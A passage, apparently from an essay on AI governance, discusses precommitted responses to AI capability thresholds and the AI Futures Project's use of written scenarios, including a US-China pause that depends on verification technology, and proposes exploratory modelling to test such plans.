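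The history that Sarma and colleagues describe supports both sides. An emergency response to the first model that passed a bar exam would have been a false alarm. But governments had not committed to act on those milestones, so their inaction doesn't show that commitments fail. A developer could make the less burdensome responses automatic and have a named group decide on the more burdensome ones by a deadline. In the example, a reading of 1.11% would automatically start the three months of preparation, and the group could still call off the pause if better tests lowered the estimate of p.

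The AI Futures Project tests policies without a computer search, by writing a detailed story in which the policy is supposed to work. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the project's forecasters wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. When they wrote the story, they found a lead-time problem, because much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist yet. They therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

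A single story can't show how often a plan fails or which combinations of conditions make it fail. The forecasters also warn against relying too much on any one scenario. An exploratory model could vary how long verification takes to develop and how fast AI advances, and find the latest the crash programme could start and still be ready in time.
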